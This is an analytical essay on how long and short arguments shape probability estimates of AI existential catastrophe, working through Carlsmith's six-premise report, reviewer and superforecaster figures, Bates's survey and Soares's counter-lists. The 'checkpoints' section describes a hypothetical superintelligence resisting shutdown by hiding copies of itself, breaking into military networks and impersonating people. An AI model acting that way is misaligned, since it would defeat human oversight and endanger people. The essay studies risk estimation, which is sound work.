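When people estimate the chance of A, the chance of B given A, and the chance of both, the third number often isn't the product of the first two, as it should be. Asking people directly for the chance of B given A can give a more accurate figure than calculating it from their other two answers. Splitting up a question that people already understand as a whole can also produce a worse answer than an unaided guess.

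Whether the errors in the parts cancel out matters more than how large they are. In the earlier chain of six steps at 90% each, the correct product is 53%. If a forecaster puts three steps a tenth too low, at 81%, and the other three a tenth too high, at 99%, the product is 52%. If the forecaster puts all six a tenth too low, it is 28%. Decomposition therefore works best when a forecaster's mistakes about different steps are unrelated, and badly when they all come from the same general hunch.

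### What this suggests about arguments over AI

These experiments were all about other topics, such as floods, juries, marbles and cars. Participants judged a sentence or a diagram, usually about something they had no strong feelings on. Someone who reads a whole book about AI has time to think of objections, and may already have taken a side. The experiments suggest which effects to look for in arguments about AI, but the effects may not be equally large there.

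The experiments suggest that readers will overrate the probability of vivid stories. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about the AI Sable and its pandemic, each event explains the next, just as the invasion of Poland explained the break in relations. A reader may find this story more probable than the bare claim that an AI somewhere would defeat humanity, although the story is only one way that could happen. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can be highly misleading as a way to estimate its probability.

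A slogan such as "everyone dies" has the opposite problem, because it leaves the reader to supply the details. Catastrophe will seem too likely if the reader overlooks the steps it requires, and too unlikely if they overlook alternative routes to it, just as a car failure can seem too unlikely when a diagram omits half the possible faults. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the reader. A newcomer may know of neither the steps nor the routes, while a specialist will fill in whichever they have spent more time thinking about.

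Brevity itself may also make a description more convincing. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) investigated whether people judge explanations with fewer causes to be better and more likely to be true, and psychologists have since found that people do use simplicity as a guide to probability. The two-premise argument about extremely powerful AIs might seem more likely to be true for this reason.

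Listing the steps required for catastrophe should lower people's estimates of its probability, and not only because they multiply figures that are too small. Catastrophe is avoided if any required step fails, so the negations of Carlsmith's six premises are six ways to survive. Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories are explicitly a list of such ways. By the formula for support, describing survival in detail lowers the judged probability of catastrophe, even if the reader does no arithmetic. Listing several routes to catastrophe should raise estimates again.

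But the choice of routes matters. One of Zhang's examples, losing the atmosphere for the sake of data centres, is an unusual way to die, just as cirrhosis is an unusual example of a disease, and it might make readers think less about more ordinary dangers. Sloman and colleagues' results suggest that adding such an example could make catastrophe less believable, even when the writer intends the opposite.

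## What happened when people judged one AI argument in long and short forms?

Carlsmith's six-premise report is the closest thing to a test of how length affects judgements about AI risk, because several groups have estimated probabilities for its argument. Carlsmith restated the argument in three premises, twelve reviewers and 21 forecasters gave their own estimates, and a survey asked 42 people about both the steps and the conclusion. None of these exercises gave the short form to one group and the long form to another, so each is weaker evidence than an experiment that did.

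### Six premises and three

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The argument covers the years up to 2070, and each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

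| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's 2021 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Damage | Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
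| Disempowerment | This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The figures multiply to 5.1%, which he reports as about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise.

The three-premise version keeps the timelines premise at 65%. Alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 35% because it no longer assumes strong incentives, without which he thinks a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive. The last premise, that misaligned systems disempower humanity to a degree that amounts to an existential catastrophe, gets 20%. The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%.

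This agreement proves little, because Carlsmith tried to make his figures consistent across the versions. He also admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises, and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. The appendix also includes optimistic versions, with premises such as "It won't be possible and financially feasible to build APS AI systems". But each of their figures is 100% minus the matching pessimistic one, so they are bound to agree.

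The two versions are also slightly inconsistent. Anybody who accepts all six premises has to accept the three, so the shorter list must be at least as probable as the longer one, but the shorter list comes to 4.6% and the longer one to 5.1%. The last of the three premises would have to be at least 23% to remove the inconsistency. The difference is too small to matter, but it is in the opposite direction from the usual complaint that long lists produce low answers.

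In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Bates points out in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that Carlsmith didn't publish new figures for the premises. Raising the first five from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46% would double the product. So would raising alignment difficulty alone from 40% to 78%. A critic could dispute either change, but the revised estimate is a single number, so readers can't tell which one, if either, Carlsmith made.

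He wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and that using high-end figures for every premise gave about 40%. With that much variation in one person, any effect of switching from six premises to three would be hard to detect.

### Twelve reviewers

Twelve people reviewed the argument and gave their own estimates. For the ten who answered in Carlsmith's format, the table lists the product of their premise probabilities and their stated overall probability of catastrophe by 2070.

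| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
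| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used a shorter format. He assigned 85% to timelines, 95% to something like alignment difficulty, and 95% to everything after that, and put the overall probability above 77%. A second anonymous reviewer gave no figure for alignment difficulty and put the overall probability below 0.001%.

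In nine of the ten rows, the stated probability is the product, allowing for rounding. Reviewers could have given a different overall figure, but the close match suggests that most simply multiplied. If so, the table contains only one judgement per reviewer and can't show whether the long form changed their minds.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the exception. The probabilities he gave the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself. His figures are consistent if about a third of the danger comes from routes in which at least one premise is false. If there are no such routes and 65% is right, his probabilities for the premises are too low. With timelines left at 77%, the other five would have to average about 97%, but his five average 89%.

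Soares's figures show how much the format could lower a pessimist's estimate. Someone who shared his views on timelines but gave 90% to each of the other five premises would end up at 50% instead of 77%. He and Eli Lifland also objected to framing the problem as a list of steps to catastrophe.

The estimates in the whole group range from 0.00002% to above 77%, a factor of nearly four million, and length can't explain much of that. Thorstad's product is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. Thorstad's figure is 400 times lower on alignment difficulty and 80 times lower on disempowerment, which together make a factor of 32,000. Even without Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer, the estimates differ by a factor of about 190, while Kokotajlo's two answers differ by a factor of 1.5.

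The long form also revealed disagreements that a single number would have hidden. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, but 95% likely that the systems would do enormous damage if the earlier premises held. The anonymous reviewer was 90% sure that people could build them, but put the chance of such damage, on the same condition, at only 10%. So a breakthrough in AI should alarm Wallace much more than the other reviewer.

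The reviewers also disagreed about the right length. The same anonymous reviewer wanted a simpler argument with less detail, while Neel Nanda wanted a separate variable for warning shots (smaller accidents that might prompt people to act in time).

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for a review of his report by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom counted as AI experts, gave estimates on their own. They then discussed the questions online as a team, joined by other superforecasters, and the group last updated its forecasts in May 2023. The table gives the median answer at each stage.

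| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters as a group, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

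The stated probability was five times the product of the medians in 2023, but only a third of it in 2022. The 2023 gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, but the most likely reason for both gaps is that multiplying medians isn't the same as taking the median of each person's product.

Multiplying the median probabilities for each premise can give a different result from taking the median of the forecasters' own products, even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters consider an argument with two premises. One assigns the premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 50% and 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. If the first two had said 40% and 100%, and 100% and 40%, the product of the medians would still be 25%, but the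 median product would be 40%.

In the individual answers from 2022, 12 of the 21 forecasters gave an overall probability that was almost exactly the product of their six figures. Two gave much higher ones. One said 5% when the product was 0.007%, and the other said 15% when it was 0.4%. The forecaster who said 5% had given 7% to damage, 5% to disempowerment and 6% to catastrophe. These numbers make little sense as conditional probabilities, but they would be reasonable as separate guesses about the chance of each event. If the forecaster meant them that way, multiplying them counted the same doubt three times.

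Another forecaster made the opposite mistake, giving premise probabilities that multiply to 16% but an overall probability of 12%. The overall probability can't be lower than the product, because a catastrophe that meets all six premises is still a catastrophe. The remaining answers were close to the product, vague, incomplete, or averages of two forecasts.

The survey explicitly mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy and included a question on whether forecasters' product differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The question was worth including, but it was a weak test because someone who has just estimated and multiplied the probabilities of six premises no longer has an independent first impression to compare with the result.

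The group also answered a direct question with no premises. They assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the board, exists by 2070. They then estimated the chance that losing control of it would lead to human extinction, or drastically curtail humanity's future, by 2200. The median was 6%, six times the group's 1% for Carlsmith's argument.

The two figures differ in more than the length of the argument. The 6% is conditional on the technology arriving, covers another 130 years, and doesn't depend on any particular sequence of events, such as damage on the way to disempowerment. The forecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, and 40% of 6% is 2.4%, so adjusting for this roughly shrinks the gap from a factor of six to a factor of about two and a half. The rest might come from the longer deadline, the looser description of the outcome, or the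 shorter format, but these numbers aren't enough to tell which.

Carlsmith's report did help show where the superforecasters disagreed with him. They were more worried than he was on the first three premises, where their probabilities multiply to 42% and Carlsmith's to 21%. On the last three premises, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They thought people would probably build systems that could seek power and would find them hard to make safe, but they expected the resulting harm to stay small. Much of the remaining disagreement is about values, because the forecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe.

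It isn't clear that more argument would close such gaps. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither side moved much towards the other. The researchers looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides together, and one of the best short-term questions was expected to close the gap by about one point.

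Changing the conclusion made more difference. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years.

### One survey with both kinds of question

Bates's 2022 survey comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same people judged both the steps and the conclusion. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises by assuming that AGI would be invented, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a step to exclude cases where people deliberately tell an AI to do something catastrophic.

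| | Product of the average steps | Direct estimate, average |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| 14 self-described experts | 29.6% | 39.1% |

The long form gave a lower answer than the short form, as Yudkowsky would predict, but only by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. Bates considered the two figures roughly the same. Over six steps, a gap of a fifth would arise if each step were too low by only about 3.5% of its value, for example 82% instead of 85%.

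Even this small difference may come from averaging rather than from the format. Suppose two people judge an argument with two steps. The pessimist gives each step 90%, which multiplies to 81%, and the optimist gives each step 10%, which multiplies to 1%. Their totals average 41%. But each step averages 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Both people multiplied correctly, and the gap appears because the person who gives one step a higher probability also gives the other a higher one. The survey could rule this out only by comparing each respondent's direct estimate with the product of that respondent's own step estimates.

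The direct estimate might also be higher because it includes routes to catastrophe that skip one of the steps. Bates listed other weaknesses, including that respondents understood "alignment" differently and that some were unsure whether to assume no other disaster came first.

Bates's headline result was a risk of 1.6%, far below either figure in the table. Bates got it with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why people see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. One low answer can make the product small, and high answers can't make up for it, because even an answer of 100% only leaves the product unchanged.

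The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, so the small values pull it down sharply. In the example with two people, picking answers at random gives 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. The ordinary average of these results is 25%, and their geometric mean is 9%. The two people's answers can therefore give 41%, 25% or 9%, depending on how they are combined.

The geometric mean is hard to defend as an estimate of how likely catastrophe is if the 5,000 results represent possible worlds. Bates reports that about 5% of them put the risk at 50% or more. Those results alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than the geometric mean of 1.6%. Several readers objected along these lines. Bates replied that the distribution matters more than any single summary of it, since people in a low-risk world should act differently from people in a high-risk one.

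The objection is weaker if the answers are competing forecasts of the same event. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, thought that a related average, the geometric mean of the odds, is a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, with exceptions. That supports combining people's whole forecasts, but Bates's method joins one person's answer about alignment to another's about disempowerment, which produces forecasts that nobody in the survey holds.

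The choice of average affected the estimate much more than the format did. Switching from the product of the steps' average probabilities to the geometric mean cut the estimate by a factor of nearly 12, while asking about six steps instead of one conclusion cut it by a factor of about 1.2.

### The old figures in late 2026

Carlsmith's first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. AI agents plan and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and large companies compete to build better ones. It is still arguable whether any current agent is an APS system. By Carlsmith's definition, an APS system can more or less fully automate the tasks at which it beats the best humans, and it uses an accurate picture of power in the real world when it plans. But the first premise only requires that such systems become possible by 2070, so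 a reader can treat it as nearly certain without deciding whether they exist yet.

If the first two premises are true, the other four multiply to 9.9%, nearly double the original 5%. In the three-premise version, setting timelines to 100% gives only 7%. The results differ because the longer version has a separate premise about incentives, which a reader can set to 100%, while the shorter one includes incentives in its 35% for alignment difficulty. Someone using the shorter version has to remember that the 35% allowed for weak incentives, raise it to 40%, and then reconsider the 20% for the remaining premise.

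The same update affects some reviewers much more than others. Wallace's estimate rises from about 2% to 21%, because nearly all of Wallace's optimism was about timelines. Aschenbrenner's rises from 0.5% to 2.6%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians from 0.2% to 0.3%. Among the eleven reviewers whose premise probabilities can be multiplied, including Soares, the median product rises from 3.5% to 21%.

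These calculations use old answers, and the reviewers might not accept them today. The figures for the later premises assumed only that APS systems would arrive before 2070. Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at 40% partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress". If the systems arrive in the 2020s, that reason for hope mostly disappears, and more years remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong. But people now have experience with real agents, and someone who has watched developers correct the agents' failures might lower the figures for damage and disempowerment.

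The 9.9% is also below the estimate of more than 10% that Carlsmith had reached in May 2022. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, his 2021 figures for the rest would not have taken him above 10%. So he must have raised his probability for at least one later premise, or made a larger allowance for other routes. If his figures for the first two premises hadn't changed and he got above 10% by multiplying, his estimate given APS systems and strong incentives was already above 19%.

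## Does a list of required steps leave out other routes and other evidence?

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives only the chance that all of them are true, and a catastrophe could still happen if one is false. He added a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate to account for catastrophes that don't fit all six.

Ana's chance of a punctual train and a free taxi is 72%. Her chance of reaching the party by eight is higher, because a friend might drive her if the train is late or no taxi is free. If the friend can drive her on half of such evenings, her chance is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5, or 86%.

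Call the route that somebody has written out R, and the conclusion C. Then

P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(not R) × P(C | not R)

If the steps of the route together entail the conclusion, as Carlsmith's do, then P(C | R) is 1 and the first term is the product of the premises' probabilities. The second term covers every other way the conclusion could come true. It can't be negative, so the product is the lowest probability the conclusion could have on those figures.

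The next table shows a tree with two branches for what could happen if people can build dangerous AI systems and have strong incentives to do so. The first row uses Carlsmith's 2021 figures, and the 5% in the second row is invented.

| Branch | Chance of this branch | Chance of catastrophe on it | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Alignment is easy | 60% | 5% | 3% |
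| Both | 100% | | 13% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives the 10%. If the invented figure were 20%, the second branch would contribute 12%, more than the branch he wrote out contributes.

Replying to Soares (2021) in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith himself described this second branch as "cases where alignment is easy but we mess up anyway". The two also discussed developers who release a dangerous system by accident, and scientists who build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith doubted that such cases make up close to half of the risk. He thought enormous damage and the loss of human control are part of basically any story of AI catastrophe. This defends his later premises well, because a step that every route requires excludes none of them. It doesn't defend his premises about incentives and alignment difficulty, which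 a route could skip.

### Which outcome needs more things to go right?

Soares's larger complaint was about which outcome gets the long list of required steps. He worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the format, because it falls between the 1.5% you get by multiplying six probabilities of 50% and the 12.5% you get by multiplying three.

Restating the premises optimistically doesn't help, Soares argued. Any one of the optimistic claims is enough for survival, so a reader who gives 50% to each of six ends up 98% sure that humanity survives. Catastrophe still needs six things to happen. Soares wanted people to write a list for survival too, and gave an example. To reach 2070 alive, humanity needs all of these:

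1. at least 20 years to prepare
2. an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy
3. a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent

A reader who tries to be modest might say 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares said these weren't his own numbers.)

Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that the result depends on humanity needing all three items, which nobody should be certain of. Humanity might survive with only ten years to prepare, for instance. If it has a 20% chance of surviving whenever at least one item is missing, its overall chance rises from 22.5% to 38%. The probability of meeting every requirement on a list is therefore an upper limit on the chance of survival only if every item is really required.

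Eli Lifland made a related objection in his own review. He thought people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will release an AI that disempowers everyone, much as players of a strategy board game aim for positions from which they can expect to win. Carlsmith's list encourages readers to picture one AI, or one group of them, and ask whether it would take over. But that state requires every developer to hold back. If 20 developers each independently have a 97% chance of never releasing such a system, the chance that nobody releases one is only 54%. Carlsmith answered that a full account of winning would have to cover misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI, which were outside his report. Lifland agreed about the other dangers but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe.

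EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith's model as its conjunctive example, because all six conditions must hold for catastrophe, and Soares's as its disjunctive example, because any one of several conditions can cause it. These labels can exaggerate the difference, since any list of things that must all happen for catastrophe is also a list of ways to survive, and any list of things that could each cause catastrophe is also a list of things that must all be avoided to survive. The disagreement is about which items are necessary.

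In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90% and listed more than a dozen things that have to go right. For example, a leading organisation must have enough time to align its system before a rival releases a dangerous one. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Soares admitted that some items could substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

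A commenter called titotal noticed a hidden premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. If it might fail, humanity could miss several items on the list and still survive. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is easy to beat. In Go, he wrote, only a year separated the first AI victory over a professional from the last professional victory over a leading AI. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger wrote that a scientifically capable AI could quickly outperform people thanks to any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. Having several possible routes makes the hidden premise more likely, but being much better at science is not the same as being able to defeat humanity, so the premise needs a further argument.

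Soares also expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, using a long list to make survival look improbable. He agreed that the items are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 10% chance of handling AI competently, and that each of 15 items has a 98% chance of going right if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The chance that all 15 go right is then about 7.4%, nearly all of it from the competent case.

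Adding ten more items to the list lowers the 7.4% only to 6%. Soares made the same point, writing that "no amount of listing out more problems" can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. So his 90% depends little on the length of his list and mostly on one judgement, that humanity is unlikely to become much more competent about AI than it has been about other things.

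### Checkpoints

Some critics use a long list to argue against AI existential risk. They say a superintelligence would have to get past many points at which people could stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this "checkpoints for intervention" argument from the popular press and restates it as a set of premises.

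The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version, which is that anyone worried about a malevolent, all-powerful computer can simply not build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine Noema that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have a reason to preserve them until the whole economy ran without human labour. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.)

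Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

1. deciding whether to build a superintelligence
2. giving up control of the resources it needs
3. automating the whole economy
4. giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
5. shutting it down if it becomes a threat

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that only the first of the five checkpoints is promising. By the time people reach the other four, the superintelligence already exists, and the abilities that would get it past one would help it past the rest. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. The first checkpoint works only if people recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will do either. AI models have gained abilities that nobody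 predicted, and when an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading company joined.

The argument also moves from what people could do to what will happen. Someone very worried about AI can accept its formal conclusion, which is only that humans are able to prevent a catastrophe.

The disputes over checkpoints and over Soares's list both depend on correlation. Suppose there are five safeguards, each with a 50% chance of holding. On the checkpoints view, catastrophe happens only if all five fail, whereas on Soares's view one failure is enough.

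| How the safeguards are related | Chance of catastrophe if all five must fail | Chance of catastrophe if one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3% | 97% |
| Four hold or fail together, one is independent | 25% | 75% |
| All five hold or fail together | 50% | 50% |

Correlation raises the chance of whichever outcome needs five things to happen. In the last row the five safeguards act as one, so it no longer matters which outcome needs all five. Swoboda and colleagues' criticism is similar to the middle row, except that they also think the four later checkpoints are weak. If those four hold or fail together and have only a 5% chance of holding, the chance of catastrophe in the first column is 48%, barely lower than if the first checkpoint were the only one.

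### Five stages and what they leave out

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The review lists five things that might save humanity and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed. Max Harms objected to something at every stage.

| What might save humanity | Bentham's Bulldog's figure | Harms's objection |
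|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligence | 10% | This includes a global ban, which is what the book asks for |
| Ordinary training aligns it | 70% | Training rewards behaviour that looks good, and current AIs aren't aligned either |
| Better methods align it | 70% | Some of the reasons for hope already appeared at the previous stage |
| People shut it down after a near miss | 60% | Several things would all have to go right |
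| It can't defeat humanity | 20% | By this stage it exists and nobody has stopped it, so it could probably get money, allies and laboratories |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger called even this level of risk insane, and noted that it would make dying from a misaligned superintelligence much more likely than dying in a car accident.

Harms complained that the list leaves out other routes to catastrophe. A superintelligence might faithfully serve somebody evil. Even if nearly all AIs were aligned, one rogue AI might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everything alive. People might also lose control gradually, as AIs outcompeted them or pushed them to give up more and more to keep pace. There may also be dangers nobody has thought of yet.

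Bentham's Bulldog had a separate estimate for some of this, about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as misuse. If the two estimates don't overlap, the total is 10.6%. The 2.6% for the route that the blogger multiplied out, which was never meant to cover the others, is only about a quarter of that. Harms also conceded that counting misuse in favour of a book about misaligned AI comes close to changing the argument, but thought it fair because the book's practical conclusion, a halt to development, would be the same.

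A safeguard that lowers the risk from a listed route may also raise the risk from one the list leaves out. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful models may reduce some dangers while making it easier for a few people to concentrate power. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects.

Harms objects that the conditional probabilities count some reasons for hope twice. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, is a reason for hope at the second stage and again at the third, even though the third stage assumes that ordinary training of this kind has already failed. If removing the repeated reasons cut the third-stage figure from 70% to 40%, the overall risk would double to 5.2%.

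Harms suggested merging the two alignment stages, which gives a 91% chance that people align a superintelligence one way or another. Anyone who would hesitate to estimate 91% directly has a reason to reconsider the two 70% estimates behind it. Harms would go further and keep only two stages, whether people build a superintelligence and whether things go well if they do. The blogger's figures give a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if they build one. Harms thinks anyone who puts that chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed.

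Harms listed five required steps of his own for the shutdown stage. The AI must do something scary, and people must notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted the blogger's own remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Using one in three instead of 60% raises the overall risk to about 4.4%.

But this is the same technique that Harms had criticised, applied to survival. A government frightened enough to fight a rogue AI would probably also be willing to ban its successors, so some of his five steps should be rated above 80%. His parody, in which 99% safety a year for a century gives a 63% chance of disaster, also applies to lists like this one.

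Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage estimate also conflicts with another by the same blogger. "The Basic Case for Doom" gives about a 6% chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence built within the next decade. The five-stage estimate is lower, but the blogger told Harms that it covers any time until the very distant future. The risk can't be smaller over a longer period, so unless the blogger changed their mind between the two posts, at least one list contains an error.

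### Lines of evidence

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a standard source for the argument that AI will ruin humanity, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger answered in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that people believe it because of "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence" rather than a crisp deductive argument, and that which evidence matters most differs from person to person.

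He then supplied five premises anyway, to help people say which ones they doubted. They concern AIs that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people can:

1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such AIs will want to kill everyone if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without such breakthroughs, they won't value it.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make them capable of killing everyone.
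4. If breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then, given the first three premises, early AIs of this kind will very likely kill everyone.
5. Breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

The fourth premise mostly joins the others together. A reader who gives each of the other four a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, is 66% sure that all four hold.

Evidence combines differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest with odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. For each new piece of evidence,

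new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Suppose a claim starts at 10%, and we find five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, which raises the probability to 78%. A sixth such piece raises it to 88%. But if an argument has five required steps, each with an 80% chance of holding, adding a sixth lowers the chance that they all hold from 33% to 26%. The argument fails if any step is false, whereas a reader who rejects one piece of evidence still has the others.

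This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If all five are reports of the same experiment, the odds double only once, and the claim's probability rises to just 18%.

The chain rule still applies to the case for catastrophe even if we accept Bensinger's answer. If a body of evidence makes a catastrophe 95% likely, it must also make each truly necessary step at least 95% likely. Chalmers can therefore still ask for the steps, and a reader who doubts one of them has a reason to doubt the overall probability, however many lines of evidence there are.

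### Dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion had this debate about twenty years earlier. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga criticised attempts to show from history that the central Christian doctrines are true. He said such an argument has to show, in turn, that God exists, that God would reveal something to humanity, that Christian doctrine is a sensible development of what Jesus taught, that Jesus rose from the dead, that God endorsed his teaching by raising him, and that God keeps the church from error in interpreting that teaching. Plantinga gave these steps what he considered generous probabilities, around 0.8 or 0.9, whose product was 0.35. He concluded that historical arguments can't make the doctrines very probable, because the probability falls at every step.

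Plantinga was criticising Richard Swinburne, who replied in a 2004 paper that he later excerpted as *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*. Swinburne first argued that Plantinga's product of probabilities is only a lower bound, because the conclusion could be true even if one of the steps were false. For example, God might have endorsed only the church's teaching, even if it wasn't a sensible development of what Jesus said. Plantinga had acknowledged that his product was a lower bound, but Swinburne thought he gave this too little attention.

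Swinburne then argued that long chains are often very probable. If you examine 90 widgets, chosen at random from a batch of 100, and all are red, you can reasonably be 90% sure that the whole batch is red. That conclusion is a chain of ten steps, one for each remaining widget. The steps must have an average probability of about 99%, which is plausible because each red widget makes it more likely that the next one is red. A page of a good history of Julius Caesar may also contain dozens of claims that are probably all true. How much the probability falls as claims are added depends on how well they fit the evidence and each other, and Swinburne thought that there was no worthwhile general rule.

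His other reply is that two claims together can be more probable on new evidence than one of them was on the old evidence. Suppose that at seven o'clock Ana's host thinks there is a 70% chance that her train will be on time. At 7:35 Ana texts that she is in a taxi. The host can now be almost certain both that the train was on time and that she found a taxi.

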